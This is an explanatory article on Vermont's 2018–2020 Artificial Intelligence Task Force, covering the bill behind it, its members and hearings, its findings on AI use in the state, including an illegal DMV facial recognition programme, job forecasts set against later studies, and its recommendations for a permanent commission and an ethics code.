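# Vermont's Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2018–2020) and its final report

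## Why did Vermont create an AI task force, and how did it work?

The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force was a temporary advisory body of 14 people that studied artificial intelligence (AI) for the Vermont legislature between September 2018 and January 2020. Legislators wanted to know how people were using AI in the state, whether state government should use it, and whether the state needed to regulate it. In its final report, dated 15 January 2020, the Task Force advised against new AI-specific rules for the time being and proposed a permanent commission, a code of ethics, and measures to support business, education and retraining.

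American state legislatures often set up task forces like Vermont's when a subject is new to them. A statute sets who sits on the task force, which questions the members must answer and when they must finish. The members hear witnesses, write a report and disband. They cannot make law or give orders to companies or state agencies. Their recommendations take effect only if legislators pass a bill or an agency acts on its own authority.

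### Three versions of one bill

The Task Force grew out of H.378, a 2017 bill to create a permanent Artificial Intelligence Commission with nine members. Brian Cina, a social worker from Burlington in his first term in the House, introduced it. The bill defined AI by consciousness, whether simulated or actual, and would have required the commission to devise a test for consciousness and work out an allocation of rights between humans and AI entities. Cina told the Burlington weekly Seven Days that he also had more practical jobs in mind: developing a code of ethics for AI research, finding ways to make state government more efficient, and promoting Vermont as "a haven for the ethical development of artificial intelligence".

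Cina did not expect the legislature to act that year and hoped only to start a discussion. Jeff Bartley, the executive director of the Vermont Republican Party, mocked the bill in his "Looney Friday" round-up with the comment "Talk about I, Robot flashbacks". Seven Days then asked Josh Bongard, a University of Vermont computer scientist who had worked on AI for years, about the idea. Bongard thought it "absolutely" worthwhile for policymakers to take up the subject and help the public understand its dangers and opportunities. He thought nobody needed to worry soon about self-aware machines, emotional machines or human-level intelligence, though he ruled nothing out, given past surprises in the field. He therefore doubted the urgency of the tasks that made Cina's proposal unusual.

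The House Committee on Energy and Technology did not take up the bill until January 2018. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018), a public log of the bill's hearings, lists five days in the House and four in the Senate. On 14 February the House committee heard Bongard, a student named Milo Cress, and Mark Combs, the chief technology officer of the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state government's information technology. The fourth witness was Bruce Duncan, managing director of the Terasem Movement Foundation, a Vermont non-profit that had built a talking robot called Bina48 to simulate a mind from one person's memories, attitudes and beliefs.

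Duncan urged the committee in writing to treat an AI commission as a high priority. He wanted Vermonters and their representatives to lead the debate on how to build trust in AI, prevent drastic failures and bring ethics into its design. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a member of the committee, told the news site VTDigger in March 2018 that he was stunned to hear about the foundation's work, which he called "very advanced, very earth shattering and right here in Vermont". Bina48 was not typical of the AI that Vermont businesses used, but the testimony persuaded at least one legislator that serious work could go on in the state without the legislature knowing about it, and he complained of "playing catch up".

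One week after that hearing, the committee was reviewing an amendment, and in March the House advanced a much smaller plan, a six-member task force that would study AI for a year. The commission was meant to make Vermont a place where people would want to come to develop AI, Cina told VTDigger, "but I think we need to learn more before we go down that road." He was also concerned about surveillance, mass data collection and violence. Chesnut-Tangerman avoided presenting the bill as a step towards regulation, saying legislators first had "to know whether we need to be regulating". One aim of the study was to find out which Vermont companies were working on AI.

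The consciousness test and the allocation of rights in the 2017 bill were also missing from the law that passed. Bongard's doubts may have contributed to their removal. A handful of part-time members could not have settled either matter in a short study, and dropping both provisions made the bill much easier to take seriously.

The House committee also heard about self-driving vehicles from Joe Segale, who directed policy, planning and research at the state's Agency of Transportation. He said conservative forecasts had self-driving vehicles making up 10 per cent of cars on the road by the 2030s, while more ambitious ones had shared automated vehicles carrying 95 per cent of passenger miles by 2030. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that legislators had little reliable information to plan with. Segale did not want them to wait for a general study of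 AI, and he recommended separate legislation in 2019 to let companies test and deploy automated vehicles and to let the state regulate them.

After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Committee on Government Operations. Its witnesses on 5 April included the heads of the state's digital services and commerce agencies, a fiscal consultant, Cina, and Darlene Furey, executive director of the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. By the time the governor signed H.378 as Act 137 on 21 May 2018, the proposed task force had grown from six seats to fourteen, and social work was among the interests added.

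### What Act 137 required

Act 137 gave the Task Force three questions. What were the benefits and risks of AI, as people were developing and using it? Should state government use AI and, if so, how and at what cost? And did the state need to regulate the field? Legislators also listed five things that the report had to contain:

1. an account of how people in Vermont were developing and using AI;
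2. a suggested wording for the definition of AI;
3. a proposal for state regulation, if the Task Force found a need for it;
4. a proposal for the responsible and ethical development of AI in the state;
5. a recommendation on whether the legislature should create a permanent commission.

This list includes weaker versions of the provisions in Cina's original bill. The 2017 ethical code became a proposal for ethical development, and the legislature asked the Task Force whether there should be a permanent commission. The definition of AI changed the most. Cina had written one into his bill, but the legislature left it to the Task Force, which eventually adapted one from European Union experts.

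Under the law, the Task Force could meet no more than ten times and was to end on 30 June 2019. That was a tight schedule for a mandate covering every use of AI in the state, whether by government or anyone else. The House version of the bill had called for a first meeting by 1 August 2018, but the members first met in September, which left them ten months.

Legislators did not keep all the seats, or all the choices, for themselves. Mitzi Johnson, the Speaker of the House, appointed Eugene Santos Jr., a professor of engineering at Dartmouth College in neighbouring New Hampshire. Cina sat as the appointee of the social workers' association, so the author of the bill took part as a representative of his profession and not of the House. Bonette, in *Vermont Releases Report by Nation's First State-Led AI Taskforce*, a news item from Dartmouth's engineering school, lists the other members by job.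 Those who matter most to the story are:

- John Dooley, a retired justice of the Vermont Supreme Court;
- James Lyall, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Vermont;
- John Cohn, a hardware engineer and IBM Fellow, who worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab;
- Brian Breslend, an engineer from the Vermont Society of Engineers, who co-chaired the Task Force;
- Mark Combs of the Agency of Digital Services;
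- Joe Segale of the Agency of Transportation;
- Michael Schirling, who had testified on the bill as secretary of commerce and had become commissioner of public safety by January 2020.

The remaining seats went to Cress, the student witness; Jill Charbonneau, president of the state AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions; Trey Dobson, the chief medical officer of a hospital group; Donna Rizzo, an engineering professor at the University of Vermont; and Christopher Herrick, a deputy commissioner of public safety. Schirling's change of job probably explains why one department had two names on the list.

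Five of the fourteen members (Cina, Combs, Cress, Schirling and Segale) had appeared before the committees that shaped the bill, which gave the Task Force some continuity with the legislators who would read its report. The group was broad for its size, with labour, medicine, law and civil liberties all represented. IBM was the only large technology company with an employee among the members. No member came from the small Vermont firms building AI products, so the Task Force would have to learn about those firms from outside.

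### Meetings, witnesses and forums

The members began with case studies of AI in use and then divided the subject by sector among subcommittees. "We segmented what we thought AI could be used for in Vermont," Cohn told Seven Days in October 2019, and the members then asked what it would do in agriculture, natural resources, industry and manufacturing, and services. He thought people tended to talk about AI too generally, and that it was more useful to ask how it would affect Vermont than to dwell on the technology.

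The task force also organized its meetings by sector. A notice on a community message board, Front Porch Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2019), announced a four-hour session in Montpelier, the state capital, on 18 January 2019 to cover medicine, health care and insurance. Experts from different fields testified, and members asked witnesses four set questions so that they could compare answers across sectors.

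The schedule proved too short, and in a February 2019 interim report the Task Force asked the legislature for more time. The members met about once a month, according to StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’*, a trade press article from January 2020. At that rate, starting in September 2018, they would have used all ten of their allotted meetings by June 2019, when the report was due, with no extra meetings for hearing the public or debating a draft.

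The legislature agreed. Act 61 of 2019 raised the limit by five meetings, to 15, and extended the end date by more than six months, to 15 January 2020. The Task Force's job seems to have otherwise stayed the same. Apart from the new limit and date, the description on the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* page matches the January 2019 notice almost word for word.

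Much of the extra time went to five public forums. The final report's covering letter dates them from July to December 2019, but its appendix lists them as running from 30 May to 17 October. Notices from the time support the appendix. Front Porch Forum's *Public Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) invited people to a three-hour evening event on 30 May at the Generator Makerspace, a shared workshop in Burlington. Seven Days reported in October that the Task Force had already held several public meetings and would hold its next one on 17 October at the Vermont Tech Jam, a technology fair in Essex Junction.

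The organisers of the Burlington forum made a broad request for "perspectives, concerns, hopes, and suggestions" on how the Task Force should direct its work. This was odd one month before the original deadline, unless the members were counting on the extension. The Tech Jam forum took place at 1 p.m. on a Thursday, at an event that people interested in technology were likely to attend anyway.

The appendix lists 18, 9, 8, 6 and 30 names for the five forums, or 71 in all, though anyone who attended more than one would be counted more than once. The attendees were too few and too self-selected to show what Vermonters in general thought about AI, but the forums did, to some extent, raise worries that the members had not expected. Cohn, who called himself a technology optimist, told Seven Days he was surprised by how much of the public discussion was about possible harms and the care that AI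 would require.

Hearing from people who had reasons to stay away was harder. Legislators had wanted the study partly to find out what Vermont companies were doing with AI, yet the Task Force depended on companies to come forward. In an interview with VTDigger (2019) that November, Cina acknowledged that a business gained nothing by approaching a public body that might recommend new rules for it, and that the worst cases were the least likely to turn up: "Unethical people don't report themselves to the government." He said that the Task Force planned to address the problem, but by then it had only two months left. The problem affects all of the members' conclusions about the need for regulation, because a lack of reported abuses was not good evidence that there were none.

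By then the members had tentative recommendations, and Breslend told the same reporter that they were likely to propose a permanent commission and a code of ethics. The Task Force held its final meeting on 10 January 2020. Its report came out five days later, on the deadline set by Act 61.

### Was Vermont the first?

In a draft of the final report, the Task Force described Vermont as "among the first states" to set up such a body, but the published version calls it "the first state". The press mostly used the stronger claim. StateScoop called the Task Force "first-of-its-kind", and Bonette wrote that about a dozen other states had followed Vermont's example. The claim mattered to some members because they hoped other states would copy their work. Cohn wanted Vermont to lead, and complained to StateScoop that "There's no federation of states talking about this."

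The claim is true only if it is limited to states, because New York City had a task force slightly earlier. The law behind it, Local Law 49, dates from January 2018, and the city set up its Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May, the month Vermont's governor signed Act 137. An automated decision system is software that makes or supports government decisions by analysing data, whether or not it uses machine learning. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the New York group had to work out how people affected by such a decision could get an explanation, how to tell whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group, what to do for those it had harmed, and how to publish enough information for the public to judge the systems.

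That was a narrower job than Vermont's, since it covered only the city government's own software and left out private industry, economic growth and education. It was harder in one respect, because the members had to design procedures for systems that city agencies were already using. The city's report came out in November 2019, two months before Vermont's, and was poorly received. Albert Cahn, who directs an anti-surveillance group, counted eight pages of policy recommendations in the 36-page report, and one of the task force's own members called it "a waste". Vermont therefore appears to have been the first state, but not the first American government, to convene a group on the subject or publish the results.

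New York State and Alabama created similar commissions in 2019, a year after Vermont. Alabama's was created in May and had 25 members according to Inside Global Tech, but 18 according to Vermont's final report. The Alabama commission's report was due on 1 May 2020 and had not appeared when the Covington lawyers wrote later that month.

Some writers were more cautious about Vermont's place. In November 2019 VTDigger called it "one of only a few states" to have begun research on the effects of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Bonette's count of a dozen unless the two were counting different things. Slone (2020), in the Council of State Governments magazine article *Exploring Artificial Intelligence*, called Vermont "one of the first". But Slone also dated the Task Force to 2019, a year too late, which would mean Vermont started in the same year as Alabama and New York State. None of these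 accounts names a state that started before May 2018.

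## What did the task force find about AI in Vermont?

Act 137 required the Task Force to suggest a definition of AI, and the members changed theirs late in the process. A draft of the final report used Merriam-Webster's definition, in which AI is a machine's capability to imitate intelligent human behaviour, or the branch of computer science that deals with such imitation. The published version instead adapts the definition in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

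Under the European definition, people give an AI system a complex goal. The system collects and interprets data about its surroundings, reasons about the results and chooses the action that best serves the goal. It may follow written rules or learn a numerical model from data, and it may adapt after measuring the effects of its earlier actions. It can be software alone or include hardware, such as a robot.

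The definition covers programs that few people would ordinarily call intelligent. Software that applies hand-written rules to applications for a public benefit could count, even if it never learns anything. This matters to a legislature that wants to know which machines help make decisions about people. The definition also avoids arguments about whether a machine resembles a human being, and it drops consciousness, the basis of Cina's definition in the 2017 bill. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how "complex" a goal has to be, so the boundary with ordinary software is vague.

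A written comment dated 7 January 2020, three days before the Task Force's last meeting, urged the members to use the European source. The comment probably prompted the change, but the only evidence is the timing. The members also condensed their draft Code of Ethics from the EU guidelines, so they could have found the definition on their own.

### Farms, clinics and sports fields

The Task Force found that small local companies, each with a single product, did most of the AI development in Vermont. People in the state were also using AI that others had built. The final report's examples include robotic milking, skin cancer screening, algae bloom detection, and automated cameras that film sports in Manchester. These examples show the variety of uses but not how common each one was.

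Milking is the best documented use. Bob Sunderland, a dairy farmer in Bridport with more than 200 cows, showed VTDigger the four robots he had bought in May 2017 for about $200,000 each. A cow walks up to the machine when she wants to, drawn by grain. A brush cleans the udder, a laser locates each teat, and the robot attaches the pumps. The machine also collects data on the cow, which its software uses to predict the best times to milk and breed her and to warn the farmer of signs of illness. The robot clearly fits the European definition of AI, but whether it fits the dictionary's depends on whether finding a teat with a laser counts as imitating intelligent human behaviour.

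Sunderland said that his milk production had risen by about 15 per cent since he bought the robots. He had also saved on wages for milking staff, but he described those jobs as undesirable and sometimes hard to fill, so the effect on employment is difficult to judge even on a single farm. This is one farmer's account, without a comparison farm, and a smaller dairy might not be able to afford $800,000.

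The industry the Task Force described had developed before the legislature asked about it. Robots of this make had been milking cows in Vermont for about a decade, and Faraday, a Burlington company that uses AI to direct marketing, was seven years old by 2019.

### What state government was doing

The Task Force had much less to report on state government. The members identified few applications already in use and said they lacked the time to work out which ones agencies should adopt. The Joint Fiscal Office, which employs the legislature's budget analysts, told them that a fiscal estimate was premature. This was reasonable, since nobody can estimate a programme's cost before choosing what to buy, but it left Act 137's question about cost unanswered. The state compiled an inventory of its systems only later.

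VTDigger described two state projects in 2019. In one, the Department of Economic Development was working with Faraday to find people who might move to Vermont. Faraday combined public data, such as the census, with information from data licensing companies to build profiles of likely movers. People who matched the profiles saw the state's advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn.

The second project was at the Agency of Transportation. The agency already sent a van around the state to photograph every traffic sign and record its position. Safwan Wshah, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, was working with the agency on a tool to identify and map the signs automatically, and he said it cut hours of work to seconds. The city of South Burlington was also experimenting with AI, through a partnership with the company Consensus AI. In June 2019 the company launched an app to ask residents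 about topics such as cycling to work and snow ploughing, analysed their answers and sent the results to city officials.

The sign-mapping tool raises few questions about rights, and projects like it may have encouraged the Task Force to state that governments had generally not adopted AI that threatens privacy. The statement was fairly accurate about Vermont's police in 2019. Brandon del Pozo, the police chief in Burlington, said that his department was in no hurry and that the city would first need ethical guidelines and a public debate. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had illegally used facial recognition for five years.

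### Facial recognition at Motor Vehicles

Facial recognition software measures a face in a photograph and searches a database for faces with similar measurements. In 2004 the Vermont legislature passed Act 154, which required the Department of Motor Vehicles to issue photo identification but forbade it to use biometric identifiers (measurements of the body) to identify applicants. The only exception was for commercial drivers, whose licences come under federal rules. The department still launched a facial recognition programme in 2012. By 2017 the database held 2.7 million images, according to Seven Days (2017), more than four for every resident of the state.

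The programme ended because the ACLU of Vermont requested the department's internal records in 2016 and spent six months reviewing them. According to the ACLU of Vermont's *ACLU Demands Immediate End to DMV Facial Recognition Program* (2017), the records showed staff using the software to run searches and share information with other state and federal agencies. The department had earlier promised not to share the database. The commissioner of motor vehicles received the ACLU's letter on 23 May 2017, and Governor Phil Scott had the programme suspended two days later.

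T.J. Donovan, the state's attorney general, then reviewed the law. On 18 July 2017 he concluded that the programme did not comply with Act 154 and that the department should not resume it without the legislature's permission (Vermont Business Magazine, *Donovan declares DMV facial recognition program illegal, should remain suspended*, 2017). He also rejected the possible defence that federal rules against identity fraud required Vermont to use biometric technology. The commissioner, Rob Ide, told the Associated Press (2017) that he would abide by the decision.

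The affair returned to the news in July 2019, while the Task Force was sitting. After reports that federal agencies had searched several states' licence photographs, Donovan told the public radio station WAMC (2019) that Vermont's sharing had been suspended since 2017. Task Force member James Lyall knew the case well because he had led the ACLU chapter when it forced the suspension.

The Task Force's statement is defensible because it includes the word "generally", and the programme was off by the time the members wrote it, but it offers little reassurance. A state department had adopted the kind of system that threatens privacy, despite a specific statute against it, and the programme ran until an outside group obtained the records. A study that relied on agencies to describe their own software could have missed another such system.

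### Forecasts about work

The Task Force found estimates that AI and automation might displace from 9 to 47 per cent of jobs, and it considered such figures inflated. It took the range from *Understanding AI's Threat to the Labor Force* (2019), an article by Will Rinehart, director of technology policy at the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. It shared one of the article's objections, that the forecasts had no baseline. Businesses close and occupations shrink in ordinary years too, so a forecast of losses means little without a comparison to the losses that would have happened anyway.

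The objection is sound, but it does not show that the figures were too high. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a forecast is too high or too low.

Stephanie Seguino, an economist at the University of Vermont, gave the members a better way to think about the range by distinguishing tasks from occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them may change a job without eliminating it. Software that writes a nurse's notes, for example, does not replace the nurse. The distinction also accounts for much of the gap between 9 and 47 per cent, which come from two well-known studies. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), rated whole occupations and put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD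 Countries* (2016), took into account that people with the same job title do different tasks, and arrived at 9 per cent.

Seguino also testified about how to share productivity gains. When workers produce more per hour, a business's owners can keep the gain as profit or share it with staff through higher pay or shorter hours, or with customers through lower prices. The split depends on bargaining power, competition and law rather than on the technology. She proposed tax and wage measures, which the Task Force declined to take up. Such measures would have reached well beyond AI, and a group that included a trade union president and business representatives might have struggled to agree on them. However, the retraining that members did propose can help a worker find another job but does not determine who gains when the same work takes fewer hours.

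The Task Force expected mid-range jobs to be most at risk and wrote that demand for programmers would "definitely increase".

The sources for the first forecast support it only in part. One was a study by MIT and IBM, whose joint laboratory employed Cohn. It analysed 170 million job postings from 2010 to 2017. According to AIwire's *MIT & IBM on Future of Work* (2019), the study found that wages were rising faster at the top and bottom of the income scale than in the middle, and that few jobs would disappear. That is evidence of pressure on middle incomes, but not of a high risk of losing one's job.

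The other source, Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?*, instead found that better-paid and better-educated workers were the most exposed to AI. It measured exposure by how much the text of AI patents overlapped with official descriptions of each occupation. People with bachelor's degrees were more than five times as exposed as people who had only finished high school. Production workers were also exposed, but most low-paid service workers were much less so. Brookings also found that small rural communities were less exposed than large cities, which is somewhat relevant to Vermont but is not evidence about mid-range pay. Exposure could mean that AI replaces a worker or makes the worker more productive, so it does not predict job loss.

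### The forecasts against later evidence

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, came into wide use only after the Task Force had disbanded, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known attempt to measure its effects on American employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The study uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month.

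They found no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. So far this supports the Task Force's scepticism about the larger estimates, but it cannot refute them, because such forecasts usually look a decade or more ahead.

The results for young workers are much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent from its 2022 level in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used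 AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complemented the worker. Seguino's distinction between tasks and occupations therefore holds up better than the forecast about mid-range jobs, because dividing jobs by pay cannot capture a gap between a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains even when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

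By contrast, a 2025 study by Yale University and the Brookings Institution found that generative AI had so far had little impact on American jobs, and that tariffs, immigration policy and the number of college graduates might matter more (Urwin, 2025, *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI*). This study and the Stanford one largely agree on total employment but differ over whether young workers' difficulties are an early effect of AI. The Stanford study has the advantage of newer data and a sample large enough to separate workers by age. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

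The forecast that demand for programmers would "definitely increase" has held up worst. In a January 2026 presentation, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used software developers as their first example of the decline among young workers. More experienced developers may still be in demand, and the forecast would be correct in a narrow sense if the occupation as a whole grew. But a student who chose programming in 2020 because they expected demand to increase would have been looking for a first job just as employers were hiring fewer beginners.

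### Bias, surveillance and online privacy

The Task Force was less optimistic about civil liberties, where its findings covered biased data, surveillance and online privacy. A system that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat any discrimination in them. If a company has mostly hired men, software trained on its records may learn to favour men. Policing adds a feedback loop, because officers record more offences in the places they patrol most, and a program that learns from those records may send them back to the same streets.

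The familiar examples came from outside Vermont. VTDigger mentioned recruitment software that selected mostly male applicants, criticism of the New York police for using data on neighbourhood incomes and demographics to direct patrols, and facial recognition that misidentified people with darker skin more often. Vermont's own case was the Department of Motor Vehicles' facial recognition programme. In the ACLU of Vermont's *ACLU Statement on Indefinite Suspension of Vermont DMV’s Facial Recognition Program* (2017), policy director Chloe White said the programme disproportionately targeted people of colour and put immigrants at greater risk of harm. The risk to immigrants was a practical one because Vermont issued driving permits to undocumented workers, whose photographs would be in a database that federal agencies could search.

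Cina told a reporter in November 2019 that he had no current concerns about specific uses of AI in the state. Lyall told the same reporter that some public schools were using technology to monitor social media, which he considered questionable, but he thought it was too early to identify other risks. Because schools are public bodies, this monitoring is a second exception to the Task Force's statement about governments and privacy, and it was ongoing at the time.

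Online privacy involved the state as a customer, because its advertising campaign with Faraday relied on personal profiles that the company assembled from public records and purchased data. The people who saw the advertisements probably would not have known why the state had picked them. The campaign was legal as far as anyone reported, and its message, an invitation to move to Vermont, was mild.

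## What did the report recommend, and why?

The Task Force, which Act 137 had directed to consider regulation, advised against new AI-specific state rules "at this time", although a majority of its members thought Vermont would need more regulation later. It wanted the legislature to start with a code of ethics and a permanent commission that would follow the technology and propose rules when the need became clear.

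Under this advice, existing laws would still apply to AI. An employer whose software rejected women would still break the laws against discrimination in hiring. Act 154, the basis for the attorney general's finding against facial recognition at the Department of Motor Vehicles, also remained in force. StateScoop's January 2020 statement that Vermont had no legislation to regulate AI was true only of laws written specifically for AI.

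### The argument over regulation

Cina had taken much the same position two months before the report came out. "I don't see any specific regulations needed at this time," he told VTDigger, adding that the state needed further discussion. Lyall agreed, even though his organisation had forced the state to shut down an illegal AI system only two years earlier. That case involved a known practice that a statute already prohibited. It is much harder to write a rule against risks that nobody has identified yet, and Lyall thought it was too early to identify most of them.

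Cohn told StateScoop that laws on algorithms, or on how companies do research and development, could unintentionally hold back innovation and business growth in Vermont. He said that whether a program should be regulated depends on "what you do with it," not on any line of code, so he wanted legislators to regulate applications of AI, such as public safety products and self-driving vehicles.

Regulating uses is practical for a small state because legislators don't have to define AI. Act 154, for example, applied to facial recognition software whether or not it counted as AI. Existing agencies also know their fields, so transport officials can judge a self-driving car better than a general AI regulator could. The approach works less well when a program has many uses or when a flaw enters during development. If a company trains hiring software on biased records, every employer who buys it gets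 the same bias, and a rule on employers addresses that bias only after the sale. Cohn's employer, IBM, had an obvious interest in keeping legislators away from research and development, but that interest doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

Bruce Duncan, who had testified for H.378 in 2018, thought the state could already do more. He accepted the case for assessing AI slowly but wanted two basic rules in the meantime. Companies that used AI would have to be open about their data and its inherent biases, and would be legally accountable for any injustices their technology caused. "If we just leave this to corporations, we've already seen the downside to that," he told VTDigger. He compared AI to fire, which people had learned to regulate and make safer instead of running from it.

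Duncan's disclosure rule would have produced some of the information about harmful uses that the Task Force had difficulty getting. The liability rule would have let injured people bring cases themselves, without the state having to hire inspectors. The two rules also support each other, since people can't sue over a decision if they don't know that software made it. However, a company may not know what biases its data contains. Legislators would also have had to decide which injustices counted and who should pay when one company built a system and another used it. The legal costs could have been serious for the one-product firms that did most of Vermont's AI development.

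The Task Force's caution was reasonable on the evidence it had, but the order of its plan carried a risk. The legislature could follow the advice against new rules "at this time" by doing nothing, while the commission that was supposed to propose the later rules needed a bill, members and money. If legislators followed the advice but neglected the commission, nobody would be responsible for noticing when the advice no longer applied.

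### The proposed commission

The Task Force wanted the proposed commission to be permanent and independent, to include legislators, and to have a small staff. It would report every year, and the legislature would have to fund it.

Santos made the main administrative case for a permanent commission. He told StateScoop that AI was "crosscutting" and that agencies badly wanted to avoid writing separate policies, only to find that they conflicted. For instance, one agency might tell people when software had assessed them while another did not. He described an independent agency where officials and the public could bring ideas, questions and concerns. He also told Bonette that the commission could limit the harm from "bad actors" by proposing legislation and advising on how AI was developing in the state.

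The argument about conflicting policies is a good reason to put one body in charge, but a weaker reason to create an advisory commission. A commission could point out a conflict and recommend a common policy, but an agency could still refuse to change. The Agency of Digital Services was better placed to make other agencies follow one policy, but it would then be judging systems it might have bought or installed itself. An independent commission would have been useful for reviewing those systems.

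Including legislators made the commission less independent in one sense, since they would bring party loyalties and their own bills. But they could also introduce the commission's recommendations as bills and defend them in committee.

The Task Force had relied on part-time members and run short of time. Even a small staff could review contracts, talk to agencies and keep records from year to year. An annual report would also give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider regulation.

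According to StateScoop, the Task Force argued that Vermont had to make its work permanent to avoid harm to civil liberties and employment as AI developed. That was a lot to expect of an advisory body. Making it permanent would give it more time to find harmful uses of AI but would not by itself make companies disclose them.

### The draft Code of Ethics

The Task Force's fourteen part-time members saved a great deal of work by condensing their draft Code of Ethics from the EU guidelines, which drew on a consultation they could not have matched. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the expert group published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the finished guidelines on 8 April 2019.

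The code has three layers, from general values to practical duties. The top layer contains five fundamental rights: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy, equality and the rights of citizens. StateScoop gives voting and protest as examples of citizens' rights. In the European text, dignity means that nobody should treat people merely as objects to sort, score or manipulate.

Four principles follow from the rights. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should leave people able to make their own decisions. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, with particular attention to vulnerable people. Fairness means that outcomes should be free of unfair bias and that people should be able to contest decisions. Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a particular result.

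The seven requirements in the bottom layer turn these principles into things an organisation can do. They are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

The draft Code stops there, but the EU guidelines also include an assessment list, a set of questions that developers and users can work through to check whether a system meets each requirement. Vermont borrowed the guidelines before this list was finished. According to the European Commission, the list's trial ended on 1 December 2019, about six weeks before Vermont's report came out, and the final version followed in July 2020, six months after the report.

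Mike Cole, who commented on the Task Force's work, objected that the condensed version left out important points. The objection has some force, because much of the European text's value is in its detail. For example, the guidelines acknowledge that the principles can conflict, and use predictive policing to show how preventing harm may limit individual freedom. They tell organisations to reason through such conflicts and document their choices. A short list of principles is easier for a legislator or a small business to read, but it can suggest that an organisation can satisfy all of them at once.

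The code also had much less legal backing in Vermont than the EU guidelines had in Europe. The guidelines were voluntary too, but they were written for countries with a binding charter of fundamental rights and a general data protection law that carried large fines. A European company that ignored the privacy requirement might well be breaking that law. Vermont had no comparable general privacy law.

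### An illustration: software that flags benefits fraud

Suppose a Vermont agency buys software to look for fraud in benefit applications. The software scores each application by comparing it with past ones, and the agency treats a high score as a sign of possible fraud. Under the seven requirements, the agency would have several duties.

| Requirement | What the agency would do |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Give staff the authority and time to overrule the software |
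| Technical robustness and safety | Measure how often the software is wrong, and have another way to process applications if it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Use only data that it has a legitimate reason to hold, and check the data for errors |
| Transparency | Tell applicants about the software, explain a flag in terms they can understand, and keep records of how it arose |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Check whether the software wrongly flags some groups more often than others |
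| Societal and environmental well-being | Consider whether fear of a false accusation would stop eligible people from applying |
| Accountability | Let auditors examine the software, and give people a way to correct a mistake |

These checks would matter because software that catches most fraud can still flag mostly honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of the applications are fraudulent. The software catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest applicants, which is 495 people. About 85 per cent of the 585 people flagged have therefore done nothing wrong. An agency that looked only at the 90 per cent of frauds caught would think the software was working very well.

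The agency could still interpret its duties loosely. The requirements set no maximum error rate, so it could measure the 495 false flags, decide that they were acceptable and carry on. It could also choose among the three forms of oversight that the European Commission lists: human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in each decision; human-on-the-loop, where people monitor the system and step in when something goes wrong; and human-in-command, where people control when and how to use the system at all. An agency that chose the second form might stop payments automatically and review them afterwards, which would matter a lot to someone waiting for rent money. Transparency also conflicts with catching dishonest applicants, since a full explanation of what triggers a flag would help them avoid one.

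If the agency ignored the code, nobody could fine it or order it to switch the software off, and a wrongly flagged applicant could not sue over the breach. The proposed commission could criticise the agency and ask legislators for a law. The applicant would keep any existing right of appeal under the benefit's rules. But an appeal is harder for someone who doesn't know that software flagged them, and nobody could enforce the requirement to tell them.

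The Task Force argued that such a code would guide both legislators and businesses. According to StateScoop, the proposed commission would maintain it as a working document so that it could change with the technology. The members also saw the code as a way for Vermont to lead. Cina told Bonette that with good policies the state could "set an example for the national conversation".

This case is stronger for people who want to behave well but need to know how. A small company could use the seven requirements as a checklist, and a legislator could use them to question an agency about a purchase. The code could become partly enforceable if agencies wrote its requirements into supplier contracts. It would do little about the unethical users who worried Cina, who could ignore a voluntary code as easily as they could avoid the Task Force. The state later went further for its own systems with the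 State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Council's *State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2023), which sets minimum requirements.

### Government, business, schools and retraining

The most concrete of the remaining proposals was for the Agency of Digital Services, which already knew the state's computer systems, to review the use of AI across state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles affair had shown why the state needed such a review, and the Vermont Legislature later wrote a related duty into law.

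Oddly, the Task Force placed this review under business incentives, while Bonette lists responsible government use as a separate recommendation. The members may have seen agencies as possible customers for Vermont's AI companies and wanted the review to show what the state might buy. But finding threats to people's rights would require different questions from finding sales opportunities, and a legislator worried about surveillance would not naturally look for the review among the business proposals.

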